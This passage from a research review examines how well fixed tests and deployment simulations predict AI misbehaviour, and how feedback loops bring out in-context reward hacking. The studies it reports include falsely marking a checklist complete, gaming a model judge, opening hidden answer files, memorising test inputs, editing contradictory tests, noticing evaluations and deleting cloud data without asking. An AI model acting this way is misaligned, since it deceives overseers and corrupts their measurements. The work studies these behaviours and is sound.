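To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations, which they could collect only after its release. Write r(X→Y) for the rate at which model X misbehaves in simulation on prefixes from model Y, and r(X) for its real rate. On a logarithmic scale, the forecast error for GPT-5.4 splits in two:

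log [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4)] = log [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] + log [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first term on the right is the error from prefix shift. Its two rates use the same model and environment and differ only in where the conversations come from. The second term is the error from environment mismatch, which arises because the simulation doesn't reproduce the live product exactly. The two errors can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

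Prefix shift is close to a direct measure of the coverage problem, since it compares an older model's induced distribution with the new model's own. The shift was modest. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5×. The very large errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they used different software from the live product, and they have since changed this.

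Some of the prefix shift may be unrelated to which model held the earlier conversation, because users' topics also change with the seasons and the news. For a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues conclude that using only the most recent conversations would probably have reduced the error.

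OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports smaller environment errors for the improved simulation. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and compared the results with real use, the median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. But the changes to the simulation were so extensive that OpenAI could no longer fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, and they went untested for a full release.

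### Simulating what the tools return

A recorded conversation contains what the model has read so far, but not what a tool will return if the model does something new. This matters most for coding agents, because evaluators often can't rebuild the state of every system the original agent used. If they run an unreleased model on the live systems instead, it could do the damage they are trying to predict.

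Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the tools' responses. They gave this tool simulator four aids:

- the original trajectory, so that it could return the same result for the same request and reproduce failures such as a lost connection
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
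- read-only access to network services

They tested it on about 120,000 coding trajectories from OpenAI's own employees, with GPT-5.5 replacing GPT-5.4 for the final turn. A judge model received the real and simulated endings in random order and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time with no aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

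GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so it may have missed flaws in its own simulations. In OpenAI's two later system cards, where GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge, the figures were 42% and 42.6%. Stronger evidence is that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding work with simulated tools, it misbehaved at about the same rates as it had in the real work.

With the tool simulator, however, the test no longer has fixed inputs, because the simulator's answers become part of the model's input within the resampled turn. This makes it a closed-loop evaluation that starts from a recorded prefix. Williams and colleagues therefore had to build a loop to test work in which the model's actions have consequences. They also note that the original trajectory helps the simulator less when the new model takes a very different path from the old one.

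OpenAI has since used the method on new coding models. It predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously harmful actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5, and then saw a rise of similar size when it monitored real use by its employees. This is good evidence for the method, though some of the prefixes came from a late trial version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Those prefixes would have made the set more like the model's own induced distribution than a predecessor's histories alone. For GPT-6 Astra, the simulation covered 54,218 tasks and produced 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both counts come from simulations, so they rank the models but don't establish how often either one misbehaves in practice.

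### Whether the models recognised the test

Recorded prefixes have an advantage unrelated to feedback, which is that they look like real use because everything up to the last message is real use. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each trajectory came from a test, searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and searched that reasoning for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about oversight, such as how someone will grade the reply.

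| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy identifies the trajectory as a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model reasons about oversight | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

In the simulated conversations, the separate copy flagged a possible test 5.1% of the time, and all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. The conventional tests were recognizable mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the false alarms in real conversations occurred when users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

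This was an easy case for the method, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In the later coding simulation, GPT-6 Astra continued work by a mixture of models, and the tools were simulated too. OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's trajectories, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed these signs, GPT-6 Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Rates of metagaming were almost the same in simulation and in real use. A recorded prefix therefore removes many of the cues that a model is being tested, but apparently not all of them for coding agents.

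### Histories from much older models

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users in it got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrote the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

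The average error with WildChat was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For some categories, the grader needs the model's private reasoning, which outside researchers usually can't read either. Without that reasoning, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, although the difference was not statistically significant.

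These results support the objection more than one might expect. The replies in WildChat's histories came from models several generations older, and the topics were out of date, yet the estimates were usually within a factor of three. If a new model's misbehaviour in chat depended heavily on its own earlier replies, estimates based on older models' replies should have been much less accurate.

### What simulating more turns added

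In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues let the simulation continue for several turns instead of one. They found no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

This finding counts against the general argument as applied to ordinary chat. Over several turns, the new model's own replies make up more of the context, so the context should move closer to the model's induced distribution. If the difference mattered much, the forecasts should have improved. Together with the modest prefix shift and the WildChat results, the finding suggests that for most of these 20 behaviours, an older model's conversations already cover the situations in which a new chat model misbehaves.

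The finding is weaker evidence than the study's main results, because Williams and colleagues report no figures for these experiments. A small benefit would also have been hard to detect, because a behaviour that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 conversations turns up about ten times in 200,000, and chance typically moves that count by about three. Errors in the simulated environment were sometimes far larger than any plausible gain from extra turns. Simulating more turns also requires a user simulator, whose mistakes could cancel out the benefit. OpenAI itself says that simulating several turns may be an important way to improve the method.

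### Where borrowed histories stop working

Even if the finding is right, it doesn't show that evaluators can do without feedback. Both the one-turn and the several-turn simulations started from real conversations, which already included feedback between an earlier model and its users. The experiment tested whether more rounds with the new model add anything to that earlier feedback. It didn't compare either simulation with inputs produced without a feedback loop.

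Borrowed histories also work only as well as the old model resembles the new one. Suppose the invented email agent is about to replace an older agent. The evaluator takes the older agent's histories from each of its first ten days and has the new agent write the next subject line. The new agent drifts as in the earlier example, so its true loop score is 30%, but the forecast depends on the older agent:

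| Older agent's daily chance of moving one step | Forecast harm rate for the new agent |
|---|---|
| 0 (always honest) | 0% |
| 0.1 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 20% |
| 0.4 (same as the new agent) | 30% |

If the older agent drifts at nearly the same speed, the forecast is off by a factor of 1.5. If the older agent was always honest, the test shows no harm, because a single reply can take the new agent only one of the three steps. Simulating more turns would help a lot in that case, but the first harmful email could not appear before the third simulated day.

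GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 evidently behaved similarly, since GPT-5.2's rates predicted GPT-5.4's about as well as the simulation did. A study of two such similar models doesn't show how well the method would work for a model that behaves very differently from its predecessor. The WildChat result is somewhat reassuring on this point, but only for chat.

Grading only the last reply also limits the finding because some harms may consist of many replies, none of which is bad enough to flag on its own. The grader would miss such a harm in both the simulation and real use, so the forecast would look accurate. Emotional reliance, the category for replies that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the model, seems a likely place for such build-up. The simulation forecast 10.6 flagged replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, slightly below GPT-5.2's rate, and the real figure was 32.1. However, prefix shift can explain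 at most a factor of 2.5 in this threefold error, so some of it must have come from the environment, and the study doesn't show that build-up contributed.

OpenAI has kept closed-loop tests for mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra system cards both include conversations in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes, and the grader checks every reply. OpenAI says some problems may emerge only over long exchanges. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so the scores don't estimate how often such problems occur in normal use.

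Williams and colleagues don't claim that the method would hold up if a new model could do much more than the old one, for example because it had new tools. People don't ask a model for things they know it can't do, so the old conversations would contain few of the relevant requests. The method also can't measure very rare events, and OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the bias, but they acknowledge that this wouldn't help if the old conversations never prompt the new behaviour.

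## Experiments in which reward hacking appears after several rounds

Williams and colleagues found little benefit from simulating more turns of ordinary chat, but models in ordinary chat rarely have a score to raise. Other researchers have built loops in which the model sees a score, or something close to one, and can try again. The first round gives roughly the same result as a single-turn test, so comparing it with later rounds shows what such a test would miss.

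### Essays rewritten for a model judge

An early experiment used college application essays. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, gave one language model two roles. As the judge, it scored an essay from 1 to 10 and wrote comments. As the author, it rewrote the essay in response. The loop ran for five rounds, starting from each of 23 essays by real applicants. (This is one of two 2024 papers on in-context reward hacking by different researchers named Pan.)

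The judge's overall mark was the proxy score. For an independent measure, Pan and colleagues hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to mark the essays with the judge's scoring guide. Three of them marked each essay, and nobody marked more than one essay from the same run.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the rewritten essays much higher than the readers did. In the last round, the readers' scores fell while the judge's stayed high. A fixed test of the judge on the original essays would have shown no problem. A test of a single rewrite would probably have looked good too, because the readers' scores for everything in the scoring guide except grammar and punctuation stopped improving after the first round or later declined.

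As a control, another copy of the judge marked the same essays one at a time, without the conversation history, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. So the scores were inflated because the judge had read the earlier drafts and its own earlier comments, not because the essays would mislead GPT-3.5 in general.

Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. The gap between judge and readers appeared when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of text can't fully explain these results, since the mismatched pairs had more to read than the pairs with one round each. Pan and colleagues hypothesize that a shared history leads both roles to misread the scoring guide in the same way.

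GPT-4 showed less of the effect, and the readers' scores for its essays rose towards the end. Both models are long out of date. The study also had no condition in which the author rewrote the essay five times without a judge, so the late decline with GPT-3.5 may come from repeated rewriting rather than from trying to raise the judge's marks.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar, more recent example, in which a loop revised a defect-finding agent and used a model judge to check the agent's reasoning. The share of cases that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change. The loop had only changed the wording of the agent's answers to something the judge would accept.

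### Trying again after a low reward

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, studied a plainer kind of misconduct. In their loop, a model's attempt at a task earns a numerical reward. If the reward is below the required level, the harness shows it to the model and asks the model to reflect on how to improve. The model then tries again with the whole history in its context. The run ends when the model reaches the required reward or runs out of attempts.

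In one task, a user asks whether everything on a checklist was done before an expensive training run began. The model was responsible for some of the items, and it is now too late to do them. An honest answer earns a reward of −1, and the model can earn the full reward of 1 only by falsely recording that the checklist is complete.

GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,240 single attempts. GPT-4o did it in 0.2% of single attempts and o1-mini in 1.1%. In the loop, GPT-4o-mini did it in 2% of runs, and the rate for the other models rose as high as 97%.

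The extra chances that come with several attempts per run explain little of this increase. At 1.1% per try, ten independent tries would include at least one false report only about 10% of the time. GPT-4o-mini produced no false reports in 10,240 tries, so its true rate is very probably below 0.03%, and ten independent tries would include a false report less than 0.3% of the time, compared with the 2% observed. Something in the feedback or the reflection made the false report more likely, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the low reward from that of the request to reflect on it.

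The loop did not bring out every kind of misconduct. In the most serious task, a model could succeed only by editing the code that computed its own reward, and neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini ever did so in the loop.

The study also has no independent measure of harm, because the reward itself detects the misbehaviour. This makes scoring easy, but honest work never earns the reward, so every round pushes the model in the same direction. McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their results show that models can discover a dishonest answer through feedback, but not how often they would choose one if honest work also earned the reward. The false reports may not all have been deliberate deception, because some models tried to help by completing the missing items, although the prompt said it was too late.

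### Ten games with a memory

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on text games that they could win either honestly or by opening a file containing the answer. One game was Wordle, in which the player has a few attempts to guess a five-letter word and gets feedback on each guess. The researchers hid the file in a simulated file system that the agent could browse. Winning was the proxy score. For the independent measure, a program recorded a hack whenever the agent opened the file, so the study didn't depend on a model judge.

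Each run was ten games in a row, and the agent remembered all the earlier ones. Roth and colleagues ran GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 20 times each and plotted the share of runs that had included a hack by each game. The first hack often came only after several games of ordinary wins and losses. A test that stopped after one game would have missed the hacking in many of these runs.

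However, a late first hack doesn't prove that the earlier games made hacking more likely. If an agent had a 20% chance of opening the file in every game, regardless of earlier games, more than half of its runs would get through three games without a hack, yet 89% would include one by the tenth. Repeated single-game tests would measure that 20% correctly. A rising chance of hacking among runs with no hack so far would be evidence that experience had an effect. Twenty runs per model are too few to measure this well.

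Agents also hacked within a single game when the game was hard enough. In separate one-game runs, Roth and colleagues cut the guesses allowed in Wordle from six to as few as two and made two other puzzles harder in similar ways. The agents in these runs could also exploit a bug planted in the game's code. Hack rates rose with difficulty for most models and games, so how much hacking a one-game test misses depends partly on how hard the evaluator makes the game.

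In the ten-game runs, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but the pattern may partly reflect differences between runs. For example, the agent might hack in 90% of games in half of the runs and never in the other half, regardless of what happened in earlier games. The overall hack rate would then be 45%, but the rate in games that follow a hack would be 90%, even though no hack caused another.

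Some direct evidence suggests that memory plays a part. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning mentioned the file it had used in the previous game and whether the same approach would work again. An agent that has the answer's location in its history doesn't need to search for it. To measure the effect properly, a researcher could remove the first hack from a run's history just after it happens and see how often the agent still opens the file in the next game.

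Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never hacked in the ten-game runs, but this isn't strong evidence that they were more honest. In another Wordle experiment, both models opened the answer file in every run when the prompt gave its location, and in no run when they had to find it themselves. They probably didn't look for the file in the ten-game runs either, although giving them the location may also have suggested that they were allowed to read it.

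Some of the recorded hacks could have an innocent explanation. The standard prompt mentions the file system and doesn't forbid the agent from looking around in it, and the paper accepts that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. Curiosity is a less plausible explanation when an agent opens the answer file in game after game.

### False test results

The earlier example with two wrong tests comes from Chen and colleagues' coding loop, in which a model can reward hack just by treating the test feedback as correct, without taking the initiative to open a hidden file. For each of 184 programming problems, they swapped the expected answers of two public tests. The loop runs for up to eight rounds of feedback, each reporting one failed public test. The public tests provide the proxy score, and the correct hidden tests provide the independent measure.

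All six models in the study produced fewer correct programs at the end than at the start. One of them, a small Qwen3 model that Chen and colleagues had trained for multi-round coding, fell from 47.0% correct before any feedback to 41.4% after eight rounds. A single-turn test would have recorded the 47.0% and no hacking, because the model had not yet seen a false result.

For most models, the largest drop came in the first round of feedback. The design makes this likely because a model that solves the problem on its first attempt fails only the false tests, so it is certain to see one next. One round of feedback would therefore be enough to expose the weakness in most of these models.

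Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, kept getting worse as the rounds continued. It kept improving on the original problems with correct tests, which suggests that the false feedback caused the decline, not just the longer context or the model's own accumulated errors. GPT-5's accuracy went up and down. It tended to change its program to satisfy the latest test and then undo the change when a correct test failed, so its measured accuracy depends partly on the round in which the evaluator stops.

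Chen and colleagues also used GPT-5 to label the errors in the bad revisions, and its labels matched their own in 47 of 50 cases. Most models usually ended up solving a different problem from the one they had been given, as if correcting an initial misreading. Writing the false answer directly into the program was less common, but the trained Qwen3 model did this in 435 of its 855 bad revisions. Before that training, it had made 229 bad revisions in total. Training with reliable feedback may have made it too likely to follow feedback.

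When the researchers added false feedback to the training data, the number of bad revisions fell to 85, and accuracy rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over the eight rounds. They made the new training examples by replacing the feedback in recorded histories, without running the loop again. An evaluator who knew which false feedback to insert could make fixed test prompts in the same way.

### Tuning against a public test set

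*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a longer and freer loop. The agent receives a table of training data, a public test set and a program that makes predictions. It edits the program, scores it on the public test set, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats until its time runs out. The public score is the proxy, and the independent measure is the program's score on a test set that the agent never sees. Seven agents each attempted 180 versions of the tasks.

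Every task contains a shortcut that raises the public score but doesn't work on the held-out set. In one task, each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device. The value to predict is

y = β·x + bₑ + noise,

where x stands for the row's 50 features, β for a fixed set of weights, and bₑ for an offset that is the same in all rows from entity e. The three terms contribute about 40%, 40% and 20% of the variance in y. The features reveal only the first term, so the best prediction from them has a typical error of √0.6, or about 0.77 standard deviations. But the public test set contains the same entities as the training data. An agent can average the four training values for an entity and reduce the error to about 0.5. All the entities in the held-out set are new, so the agent has no earlier values to average.

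In another task, the labels are coin flips, so no honest method can be expected to beat 50% accuracy. The loophole is that the agent can score its predictions repeatedly. The smallest version has 20 public test rows. A random set of predictions has a 6% chance of getting at least 14 of them right, but with 50 independent random sets, there is a 95% chance that at least one will. An agent that keeps whatever scores best will therefore appear to make progress, even if no single round looks like cheating.

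Two model judges classified the final submissions and labelled 57.1% of them as reward hacking on average. Rates by model ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. More than half of Kimi's runs recorded no experiments, and its rate in the rest was 46.8%. By task, the rate was 82.5% with repeated entities, 72.5% with near-duplicate rows, and 16.3% with coin flips. Agents therefore hacked most often where the data contained a ready-made shortcut, and least often where they could gain only through repeated scoring.

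Prasad and colleagues don't break these results down by round. The instructions require an agent to begin by scoring the unchanged program, so the first round contains no hacking. After that, an agent could notice the repeated entities in the data and exploit them in its first edit, before it had learned anything from feedback. They report that in about 76% of comparisons between a hacking run and an honest run by the same agent on the same kind of task, the hacking run had more changes that the agent had decided to keep. This could mean that hacking builds up over the rounds, but a good shortcut would also produce more improvements to keep.

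In the coin-flip task, both judges agreed on 41 cases of hacking. The evidence for all 41 came from the run's history, not from the submitted code, so someone who reviewed only the final program could have missed them.

The 57.1% figure depends on a broad definition of hacking. The judges could count a submission as hacking if it did much worse on the held-out data, even if the agent had reached it through ordinary optimisation. Averaging an entity's past values is also a sensible method if the same entities will appear again. It is harder to defend in the half of the runs where the instructions warned specifically against exploiting repeated entities, but the hacking rate in those runs was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. The judges' labels are also imperfect. Each judge agreed with human reviewers on 19 of 25 usable cases, most of them chosen because they were difficult.

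### Hacking that was there from the start

In some loops, a model behaves much the same with or without feedback. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written specification. They told the agents to follow the specification, so any agent that passed the tests had cheated, for instance by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them.

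On tasks from real software projects, the models cheated in 33% of cases on average when they could submit only once, and in 38% when they could submit several times and received feedback on failed tests. Most of the cheating therefore didn't need feedback on a failed submission. A single submission is not quite a single round, though, because the agents could use tools before they submitted. Letting models stop and ask for human help had a much larger effect on some of them. It reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%.

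Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tracked hacking through the course of long programming projects. An agent builds a program such as a database or a compiler and can see tests of each feature on its own. Hidden tests use the same features in combination. The measure is

Δ = s_val − s_test,

where s_val is the share of visible tests passed and s_test is the share of hidden tests passed. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search for a better program. It grew in the later steps for Codex and Claude Code, and the worst cases often became more severe as the search went on.

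A positive Δ can occur without reward hacking, because an agent that tries honestly but can't make the features work together will also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is consistent with either explanation. But Zhao and colleagues found unmistakable cases of hacking, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a table of memorised test inputs.

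Hacking can also decrease over more rounds. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly rewrote their own harness, with a grade determining which versions were kept. On 38 held-out cases from a different kind of task, the original agent hacked in 55%, an intermediate version in 39% and a late version in 32%. The sample is small, and the results don't show which rewrites caused the drop.

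The experiments differ in whether the first round would have revealed the problem:

| Experiment | Length of the loop | At the start, or with one try | Later in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 5 rewrites | Judge and readers agree on the original essays | Judge's scores stay high while readers' scores fall |
| McKee-Reid and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | Up to 10 attempts | 0% false reports | 2% of runs |
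| Roth and colleagues, three models | 10 games | Many runs clean in the first game | First hack often after several games, then usually repeated |
| Chen and colleagues, trained Qwen3 | 8 rounds of feedback | 47.0% correct, no false feedback to follow | 41.4% correct |
| Prasad and colleagues, seven agents | Until time runs out | Clean by design | 57.1% of final submissions |
| Zhong and colleagues, average of models | Several submissions | 33% cheating | 38% cheating |
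| Zhao and colleagues, three agents | A long search | Gap already present | Gap persists and sometimes grows |

The difference may be due to what the models could know at the start. The agents in Zhong and colleagues' study could read the contradictory tests before writing any code, and those in Zhao and colleagues' study could see which features the tests covered. By contrast, GPT-4o-mini did not know that an honest report would get a low reward until it received that reward, and the Qwen3 model had no false result to follow until the harness supplied one. The Wordle agents fall in between, because they had to look for the answer file, which was there from the first game.

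If this is right, a fixed test that includes the loophole will catch much of the hacking when the loophole is plainly visible, but not when the model learns about it from feedback. However, this explanation was formed after the results were known, and the experiments behind it used different models and tasks. *BAITBENCH* could be used to test it, because its shortcuts based on repeated entities and near-duplicate rows are visible in the data from the start, whereas the coin-flip task rewards repeated scoring. Prasad and colleagues have released annotated transcripts, which other researchers could search for the round when each agent first used a shortcut.

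## Telling the effect of feedback from the effect of length

When a model does worse in round ten than in round one, feedback is only one possible cause. By round ten its context is longer, the requests may be harder, and it has had more chances to fail. If the longer context causes the decline, an evaluator could find the problem using a fixed test with long inputs and wouldn't need a loop.

### Rival explanations and their controls

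Models often do worse with longer inputs, whatever the inputs contain. To test for this, an experimenter can replace the earlier rounds with irrelevant text of the same length and then make the round-ten request. If the model does just as badly, length is enough to explain the drop in performance.

Later requests may also be harder because they build on earlier ones. To test for this, the experimenter can keep the requests the same and replace the model's earlier outputs with another model's. If the model still does badly, its own outputs are probably not the cause. Williams and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they measured prefix shift. The comparison can miss a real effect of feedback if the two models make the same mistakes.

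Extra rounds also give a model more chances to change its answer, even if it ignores the feedback. To control for this, the harness can withhold the feedback and ask for another attempt. Or it can shuffle feedback between runs, so that the model receives responses with the right length and tone but written about another run's work. Pan and colleagues' essay experiment had no such control.

More rounds also mean more chances to fail. If a model fails with probability p in each round, regardless of what came before, the chance of at least one failure in T rounds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. With p = 5%, the chance is 40% over ten rounds. To control for this, evaluators can run a set of independent attempts, each starting from a fresh context. The attempts need some randomness, because always picking the model's most probable next word gives the same answer every time.

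### A low score for whole dialogues

*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on 2,620 dialogues of three requests each. The first request is deliberately vague, such as asking when a "big game" is on without naming the sport or the team. The agent has to ask for the missing details and then call the right software functions. A simulated user answers its questions and makes two follow-up requests that build on the conversation. A model judge decides whether the agent has resolved each request.

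The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 69.6% of the requests, but it resolved all three requests in only 39.8% of the dialogues. This drop is no evidence of a harmful loop effect, because the agent would do even worse if the three results were independent. It would then resolve all three requests in 0.696³, or about 34%, of the dialogues.

The result doesn't rule out a loop effect either. Gholami and colleagues suggest that some problems are simply harder than others, or that an agent which finds the right tool early tends to keep succeeding. The second possibility would be a helpful loop effect, but differences in difficulty alone could explain the result. If the agent had an 87% chance of resolving each request in half of the dialogues and a 52% chance in the other half, and no request affected the next, it would resolve 69.5% of requests and complete 40% of dialogues. A somewhat larger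 spread in difficulty could even hide a harmful loop effect.

The scores by position in the dialogue are more informative. All nine models did best on the opening request. Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on it, then 65.4% and 68.6% on the follow-ups, while GPT-OSS-120B went from 65.2% to 51.5% and 49.0%. However, the follow-ups are different requests, and the judge sees only the tool results from the current one, so it may penalise an agent for correctly reusing an earlier result. GPT-OSS-120B also left out the command that closes a request in more than half of its dialogues, which accounts for part of its decline. A better test would put each follow-up in a fresh conversation, with the facts needed to answer it, and compare the scores.

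### Requests that change along the way

Harder requests can produce a large decline even when the user doesn't respond to the model. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, turned problems with known answers into conversations of up to seven turns. The user's messages were mostly scripted. Each one added a detail, revised an earlier one or switched to a different task, and the last message always completed the original problem. GPT-5.5 solved 99.0% of a set of school mathematics problems when it got each problem in one message. After six changes, two of each kind, it solved 80.5%.

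The kind of change mattered more than the number of turns. In three-turn conversations with only two changes, GPT-5.5 scored 96.0% when the user revealed details, 97.0% when the user revised them and 87.5% when the user switched tasks. However, a task switch may also have added more text.

On a set of database questions, GPT-5.5 scored 80% with a single message and 65% after task switches. When every message restated everything the user wanted at that point, the score after task switches rose to 75%. So most of the drop seems to come from the model losing track of the request. Its own earlier replies, which were in its context throughout, may explain some of the rest.

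A model that runs into limits set by the evaluator can also appear to have lost ability. GPT-5.1's score on coding tasks fell from 72% to 0%, but Tack and colleagues report that it tended to use up its 100 tool calls per turn or run out of time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the same tasks fell from 86% to 84%.

### Errors in the model's own history

Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment separates the effect of the model's earlier mistakes from the effect of length by varying only the share of wrong answers in the history. They scored each answer by whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, so one wrong total didn't automatically make every later answer wrong. They use the term self-conditioning for the drop in accuracy caused by earlier errors, beyond the drop caused by length.

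The two effects were easiest to distinguish in very large models. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. But their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. A long fixed test with a correct history would have missed this weakness, though one with errors inserted into the history would have revealed it.

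Thinking mode protected the Qwen3 models even when every earlier answer was wrong, but asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not protect them. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the thinking models to get the task right rather than to continue the preceding text. They also point out that the harness deletes these models' earlier reasoning from the context, so the models may work out each turn afresh. Shortening the history also helped models without thinking mode, but only because the task never requires anything older than the last total.

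Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read published records of failed agent runs and judged that about 20% of the failures on one benchmark, 33% on another and 48% on a third resembled self-conditioning. These figures have no control, and an agent may repeat a mistake because the same obstacle is still there, whatever its history contains.

Li and colleagues found that content mattered more than length. In the 264 conversations with a length control, replacing the model's earlier replies with short placeholders raised scores by 0.069 on average, and replacing them with full-length placeholders raised scores by 0.068.

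In ordinary chat, a model's earlier replies may matter less. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models answer later messages from real conversations with and without the assistant's earlier replies. Judged by a model, the answers got slightly worse when replies written by other models were removed, but removing the tested model's own replies often made little difference. One reason is that 36.4% of the users' messages could be answered without any earlier text.

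A model's earlier replies could still cause errors in individual conversations. In one, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method, then asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that didn't belong in the new version when it could see its earlier code, but answered correctly without that code. Huang and colleagues call this context pollution. Their average result is consistent with Williams and colleagues' finding that borrowed histories caused only modest errors in forecasts about chat.

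### A wrong count that persists

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with thinking mode off, a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step the model read a short record and wrote a line that included a running count of the records. The lines it wrote stayed in its context. It never miscounted in 20 runs.

Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record. The model miscounted in all 20 runs, and the same thing happened on a second computer. The blocks had much less effect on the other work at each step, such as adding two numbers from the record.

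Total length is an unlikely explanation for the miscounts. The harness showed each block only once and didn't keep it in the history, so at step 100 a typical input had about 6,700 tokens (word pieces) instead of 5,900. Inputs in undisturbed runs grew well beyond that by step 400 without a miscount. The miscounts seem to depend on having unrelated text close to the current record. Irrelevant text of equal length, the first control described above, can therefore do harm of its own, and an experimenter who uses it may attribute too much of the harm to length.

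A second experiment tested the loop more directly. Around step 100, Serval changed the count in the model's latest line to a number 10 too high and changed nothing else. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and the count was still 10 too high about 20 steps later. When each later message stated the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

The change didn't affect the length or the later records, so the persistent error must come from the model's own altered output. The error isn't necessarily a failure of judgement, since the task was to continue the count and nothing in the later messages contradicted the wrong number.

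Serval also tested whether a correct reminder would help when the irrelevant text kept coming. These runs lasted 200 steps:

| Text added before each record | Runs with a miscount | Lines with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| None (earlier runs) | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Irrelevant block | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant block and neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Irrelevant block and the correct count | 0 of 20 | 0% |

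The neutral text rules out the extra length as the reason the reminder worked. The reminder was also worded more like an instruction, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the number. A single reminder after the first mistake was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight returned to the correct count for at least five steps, and four of those later lost the count again.

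The count is unusually simple to carry forward, and Serval tested only small to medium-sized models from one family, all without thinking mode. Given Sinha and colleagues' results, models with thinking mode might behave differently.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

Agents sometimes repeat the same failed tool call over and over, perhaps because they don't understand the error message. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested this explanation on six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

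Each test fixed a point in a task and a call that would fail there. Gumaan measured the probability that the model would write that call before any attempt, and again after the harness had added the call and its error message to the context. The probability rose in all six models, when it should have fallen. In a choice between the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls, the average probability of the failed call rose from 6% to 54%.

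To find out why, Gumaan paired the same call with a neutral reply that acknowledged it without reporting success or failure. If p is the probability of writing the failed call, the change splits into two parts:

log p(after error) − log p(before) = [log p(after neutral reply) − log p(before)] + [log p(after error) − log p(after neutral reply)].

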